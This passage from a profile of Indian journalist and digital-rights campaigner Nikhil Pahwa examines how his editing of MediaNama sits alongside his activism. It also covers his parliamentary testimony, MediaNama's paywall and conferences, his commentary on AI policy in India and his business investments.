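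In his CVs, Pahwa gives no reason for leaving. The timing fits a shift from volunteers with other jobs to full-time staff, but that may not be why he left.

Others at the foundation continued to use the method Pahwa had used in 2015. When TRAI published another consultation paper on communication apps in November 2018, the foundation published a summary within three days. *Our Summary of the OTT Consultation Paper #SaveTheInternet #NetNeutrality* (Gupta, 2018) cut the paper from 42 pages to five. Gupta and his colleagues carried out the foundation's later work, including its 2019 Supreme Court petition against India's surveillance rules. Tech Policy Press' *Apar Gupta* describes him as having led IFF since 2018.

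### Evidence to Parliament

Pahwa says he has testified three times before Parliament's Standing Committee on Information Technology. In the CV that covers his chairmanship, he lists the subjects as paid news, net neutrality and hate speech on social media. The hate speech testimony is probably the appearance he calls "social media regulation" on his current website and "Regulating Facebook" in an older biography.

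Pahwa is the only source for all three appearances. The one on paid news is the most doubtful, because the committee's minutes record only a postponement. The older biography also omits it, though its list begins with "including" and so may be incomplete. His appearance on net neutrality is easier to believe, because he was the best-known campaigner on the subject. Gupta has also testified on it.

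Pahwa says he was also an independent member of the Delhi government's committee on public Wi-Fi, and that Delhi's Committee on Peace and Harmony called him as an expert witness when it was examining Facebook's alleged role in the riots there. For an editor whose publication covers telecom, sitting on a committee that plans a public internet service is a closer involvement than giving evidence, which journalists often do on subjects they know well.

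### An editor who campaigns

Pahwa took leave from MediaNama in 2015. When Welsh interviewed him that July, she described him as on sabbatical "while he works to secure Indian net neutrality". In 2018 he told FactorDaily that before committing himself fully he had warned his staff "we could die because of what I'm going to do". He thought the fight was worth the risk because MediaNama would not exist without a free and open internet. The danger was presumably real, since MediaNama was a small company that relied on its own income and was about to lose its founder's time. It survived and turned ten in 2018.

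In October 2018, Newslaundry summarised Pahwa's general view that activism and journalism are "two sides of the same coin". The interviewer, Meghnad S, was sympathetic, having been Satpathy's chief of staff during the defamation campaign. In the interview, Pahwa also argued that media companies should keep their funding clean because advertisers were influencing editorial decisions.

The usual rule is stricter. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells journalists in its code of ethics to avoid outside activities that may compromise their impartiality or damage their credibility, and to disclose the conflicts they cannot avoid. The code is voluntary and has no force in India, but the reasoning applies anywhere. An editor decides which stories to run and how much space the other side gets. One who is also trying to win a campaign can have as much motive to leave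 out facts that would hurt it as one protecting an advertiser, and readers cannot check what he left out.

Facebook's off-the-record meeting with Pahwa, three months before the campaign, shows how the roles of journalist and campaigner can conflict. He had already published criticism of Internet.org, but a company in the same position later might reasonably have wondered whether it was briefing a journalist or an opponent.

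His 2015 leave dealt with only part of the problem, because he still owned MediaNama, and any of its reporters who covered net neutrality were writing about a campaign run by their employer. MediaNama also had a stake in the result, as Pahwa's warning to his staff shows. The years from 2016 to 2018 are harder to defend, because he was chairman of a lobbying organisation and, according to his CV, editor of a publication that covered the same policies. The CV also omits the 2015 leave, so he may have stepped back from some stories in those years without recording it.

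Pahwa also has a good case. His years of reporting on telecom let him see the stakes in TRAI's 2015 paper. He never pretended to be neutral, and regular readers of MediaNama knew where it stood. The defamation bill raises the least difficulty, since publishers everywhere defend their own freedom to publish, and other media houses signed up to it too. Aadhaar is a broader political question, and readers might want reporting on it from someone who had not taken a side.

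Disclosure would address much of the objection. FactorDaily ended its articles about Pahwa and the defamation bill with a note naming its investors, who included Vijay Shekhar Sharma of Paytm, the kind of business FactorDaily covered. MediaNama could have used a similar note under its net neutrality stories to tell readers that its founder was running the campaign. It is not clear whether it did so in 2015. Pahwa could not easily have objected, since he had wanted sponsored television to carry labels.

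Others have usually described Pahwa as both a journalist and an activist. Waging Nonviolence called him an "activist-journalist", and The Quint introduced him as a net neutrality activist before it mentioned MediaNama. He used to do the same, with "activist" in the line under his name on his CV. He dropped the word in the 2025 version, which lists his campaigns under "Advocacy".

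## Editor, commentator and event convenor today

In his 2026 biography, Pahwa calls himself a "speaker, entrepreneur, journalist and investor". He still edits MediaNama. He also writes a newsletter about artificial intelligence, teaches people to build with it and briefs companies on it.

### MediaNama's coverage and income

MediaNama started by covering digital business, and policy has gradually become its main subject. In September 2012 its stories included Tech Mahindra's purchase of 51% of Comviva, a mobile technology company, and a court case between Google India and a company that ran matrimonial websites. It now calls itself India's "premier source" on technology policy. Pahwa's CV lists its subjects as AI, payments, ecommerce, telecom, media, speech and privacy.

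MediaNama's reporters write much of this coverage, so its articles are not a guide to Pahwa's own opinions. *Sunil Abraham and MediaNama*, an online list of its reports, includes one from April 2025 on Meta's hope that India's data protection and copyright laws would attract AI data centres. Another, by Kamya Pandey from December 2023, covers a debate about open-source AI at a conference held by the think tank Carnegie India.

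In February 2021 Pahwa put most of MediaNama's archive and some of its current stories behind a subscription. In a letter to readers, published under his first name (MediaNama, 2021), he called this the most significant change in its history. He wrote that technology policy and business had both become busier, that keeping up had been "a struggle for our small team", and that he needed money to hire more people.

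Pahwa admitted that the decision had not been easy, because he had always wanted as many people as possible to read MediaNama's work. In the letter he also took credit for encouraging the public to take part in policy-making. Most of the older coverage, which would be useful to someone answering a consultation for the first time, was now behind the paywall, though company lawyers and lobbyists could easily afford to subscribe.

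The letter also gives some idea of who reads MediaNama. Pahwa addressed people who had used it to prepare a report, a book or a presentation, or had found a job through it. He also mentioned officials, executives and journalists at other publications. Universities subscribe as well. The library of O.P. Jindal Global University, near Delhi, has a five-user licence, and readers there have to email the library for a login.

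Before the paywall, MediaNama relied more heavily on sponsors. In September 2012 it publicly thanked five of them: E2E, Indiatimes, Nazara, One97 and Spice Digital. All five were technology or digital media companies, so MediaNama depended on the kind of companies it reported on, though this is normal for a trade publication. One97 was the parent of Paytm, whose founder, Vijay Shekhar Sharma, later signed the 2023 startups' letter on net neutrality.

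Subscriptions reduce that dependence. They also help with the late payments Pahwa complained of in 2015, since subscribers usually pay in advance. He gave no prices or revenue targets in his letter, so it is unclear how much sponsorship money subscriptions have replaced.

### From #NAMA to policy discussions

MediaNama announced its first conference in August 2012, after holding three panel discussions in the preceding months. Pahwa acknowledged that India already had a "glut" of conferences on the digital and mobile industry. He complained in the announcement (MediaNama, 2012) that most of them were about the speakers and left the audience's questions unanswered. He wanted people to come for the sessions rather than to chat in the hallway.

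Pahwa described the plan as "an empty canvas" and asked readers to suggest topics and speakers, offer to demonstrate a product, or work on the design. Three years later he recruited help for the net neutrality campaign in a similar way.

Pahwa had planned the conference for late September in Delhi. It took place on 10 October 2012 at the Westin hotel in nearby Gurgaon, according to *#NAMA*, a listing by the Indian software industry group iSPIRT. It ran from 10 am to 6 pm. A showcase called #alpha let a startup or a large company present a product, partly to counter the idea that only startups innovate.

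The listing names 12 speakers, nearly all of them founders or senior executives. They included Binny Bansal, co-founder of the online retailer Flipkart, Jonathan Bill of Vodafone India, and Sharma. Nandan Nilekani, the public official among them, chaired the authority that runs Aadhaar, which Pahwa would campaign to reform five years later. The speakers were rather prominent for a conference that was not supposed to be about them, but an unknown event probably needed famous names to attract an audience.

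At least two speakers had links to MediaNama's sponsors. Sharma ran One97, and Satyan Gajwani was chief executive of Times Internet, which owned Indiatimes. Their companies sponsored the website, and both men were prominent enough to be invited anyway. Still, the industry was so small that Pahwa was inviting the same people he reported on and sold advertising to.

The events later moved towards policy, as MediaNama did. By 2021 they ran online as well as in person. In his CV, Pahwa now describes them as "capacity building", meaning that they teach people about a subject as well as bring them together.

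Pahwa also draws on the discussions in his own writing. He opened a post on open-source and proprietary AI with a remark from one participant, who had compared open-sourcing AI, which means letting anyone download and modify a model, to giving everyone a nuclear bomb. In another post, probably from early 2024, he wrote about a discussion on deepfakes and democracy that MediaNama had held that week. One participant, Gautham Koorma, had pointed out that deepfakes become much harder to detect once they are on social media. Platforms usually compress uploaded files, which can remove the traces that detection software looks for.

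This approach suits a small publication. In a single afternoon, the editor can hear several experts' views on a subject and test an argument on them before he publishes it. But a post of this kind contains only what the editor found interesting. Pahwa began the one on deepfakes with the "two things" that stood out for him, and readers who had not attended could not tell what else the speakers had said.

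### Columns, newsletters and television

Pahwa also writes for other publications. In his December 2025 CV he listed a monthly column in the Economic Times, the business daily of the Times of India group, although MediaNama had reported on the group's private treaties in 2008 and Pahwa later named the group's technology site as a direct competitor. He also listed opinion articles in Foreign Policy, Wired, The Hindu and many others. In 2023 the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, published his study of India's efforts to reduce its dependence on Chinese technology.

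His newer outlets are mostly about AI. In his *Media kit*, Pahwa says he writes on the subject through TechNik and Reasoned, which has the tagline "The world after AI". According to *Reasoned by Nikhil Pahwa*, a page on its publishing platform, Ghost, he published three posts on Reasoned between 25 March and 9 April 2026. One was about OpenAI's decision to shut down its video generator, Sora, another was about what AI "cannot steal" from creators, and the third was about what he had learned by setting up an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. These subjects are broader than MediaNama's usual coverage of Indian policy, and he seems to be writing partly as a user of the technology.

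He is also a customer of AI companies whose products could hurt publishers. In an older post, he called Perplexity, a search tool that writes answers from material it finds online, a "fascinating" application that he sometimes used to read the news, but it also worried him. He edits a subscription site, so he has an interest in whether people will pay for reporting that a machine can summarise.

Pahwa was a frequent guest on The Social Network, an NDTV programme about online news that ran for 15 months. Its anchor, Kashish Gupta, first invited him to talk about free speech and then had him back to discuss privacy, surveillance and censorship. She recalled that his arguments grew more forceful as he got used to television "but never rose in decibels". Pahwa published her comments as a reference for event organisers, so they are naturally favourable. He also lists appearances on the BBC, CNN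 and Al Jazeera, among others.

The net neutrality campaign gave him an international audience as a speaker. TED, the American conference organisation, chose him as one of 20 Fellows, and he spoke about the campaign at its 2016 conference. He returned in 2019 to run two sessions on building a movement. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, still describes him as a journalist and "digital rights activist".

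Pahwa's figures for his own output have risen quickly. In July 2024, *Nikhil Pahwa CV* (Pahwa, 2024) listed over 4,000 articles and over 10,000 people reached through events and workshops. By December 2025 he had raised these figures to over 5,000 and over 15,000, although he left the old figure of 4,000 articles further down the same page. His 2026 biography lists more than 6,000 articles. Writing a thousand articles between December and August would have meant averaging about four a day. More likely he updates the round numbers irregularly, or now counts shorter pieces. He does not explain either total, and the one for events may count repeat attendees more than once.

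### Views on AI in India

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, a five-day meeting in New Delhi for governments, technology companies and researchers. More than 35,000 people from over 100 countries registered. Pahwa thought its main effect would be inside the Indian government. He told Bansal (2026), in *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India’s AI Summit*, that such a large event makes AI a priority for ministries and state governments "even if the agenda is flat", so they adopt it sooner. He added that some of the visiting businesses might invest in Indian AI companies.

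Dhruv Garg of the Indian Governance and Policy Project, a research organisation, had a more ambitious test for the summit, which he thought should give developing countries a lasting say in how the world governs AI, including in setting technical standards and deciding where research money goes. Pahwa's prediction is more modest and easier to believe, because officials tend to work on what their government is publicising. But publicity does not guarantee funding, and Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, noted that the government had halved its budget for the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, and that Indian states were courting large technology companies for investment.

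Pahwa was much gloomier about India's own models. He said the startup Sarvam had recently released "some fairly good models", but that India still seemed to lag behind the United States and China. Far more Indians were using foreign models than local ones, which he called "a battle already lost". He attributed this to ChatGPT becoming a platform for other services, and to Google and Microsoft putting their assistants, Gemini and Copilot, into products people already used. He expected users to get used to whichever assistant was in front of them.

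Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a policy think tank, said the government was less troubled by this. She said officials believe that widespread use of AI will help India leap ahead, and do not immediately see a problem with foreign companies becoming entrenched along the way. On that view, a farmer or a clinic benefits from a useful tool wherever it comes from. Pahwa, by contrast, treated adoption as a contest between suppliers, which a country could lose even if it used a great deal of AI.

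He made a similar argument against Facebook's Internet.org in 2014, that a company controlling how people reach the internet could favour the services it chose. He is probably right about habit, although he gave Bansal no figures on usage. But "already lost" overstates the case, partly because of his own point about the summit. If ministries and states are about to adopt AI quickly, they will be large customers and could choose Indian models regardless of what ordinary users have on their phones.

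When Pahwa made these remarks, India was still regulating AI through existing law. That month the government amended its internet rules to define synthetic media and to require platforms to remove it within three hours of an order from a court or authority. In June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said a new legal framework might be needed, and in July the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said the time had probably come for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI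 models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Another government proposal would require AI-generated video to carry a label throughout. Pahwa had asked Parliament years earlier for almost the same rule for sponsored television shows, though nothing suggests the government took the idea from him.

### Companies, clients and investments

Pahwa has commercial interests in some of the industries he writes about. MediaNama's website names its owner as Mixed Bag Media, a private company. In 2025 he founded a second business, Preasy.ai. According to his December 2025 CV, he works on its product, business model and sales plan. He also advises Clairva.ai, in Singapore, and Saka Ventures, in New York. He does not explain in the CV what Preasy.ai or Clairva.ai does, so it does not show how closely their work overlaps with MediaNama's coverage.

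He has been investing in startups since 2021 and lists four: Irasus Technologies, which analyses data from electric vehicles; Power Gummies, which sells nutritional sweets; Vanity Wagon, an online marketplace for cosmetics; and Zoop, which combines AI with selling through social networks. MediaNama covers ecommerce, and new rules for online marketplaces could affect both Vanity Wagon and Zoop.

Pahwa also offers private briefings to company leaders. His page *Artificial Intelligence* advertises ten topics, from advertising to robots, and describes two briefings he has already prepared. One, on classified advertising, was for "a large, listed Indian technology company", and the other, on digital commerce and payments, was for "a large, regulated payments company". His workshops are more practical, and one teaches people with no programming background to "vibe code" a website, a small game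 and an app by describing what they want to an AI tool.

The briefings probably improve his journalism in some ways, because he learns what worries executives and has to understand a business well enough to advise it. But his CV names the four startups he has invested in and not the two clients, so a reader of MediaNama's payments coverage cannot tell from it whether a story is about a company he has briefed. There is no evidence that either client has influenced what MediaNama publishes.
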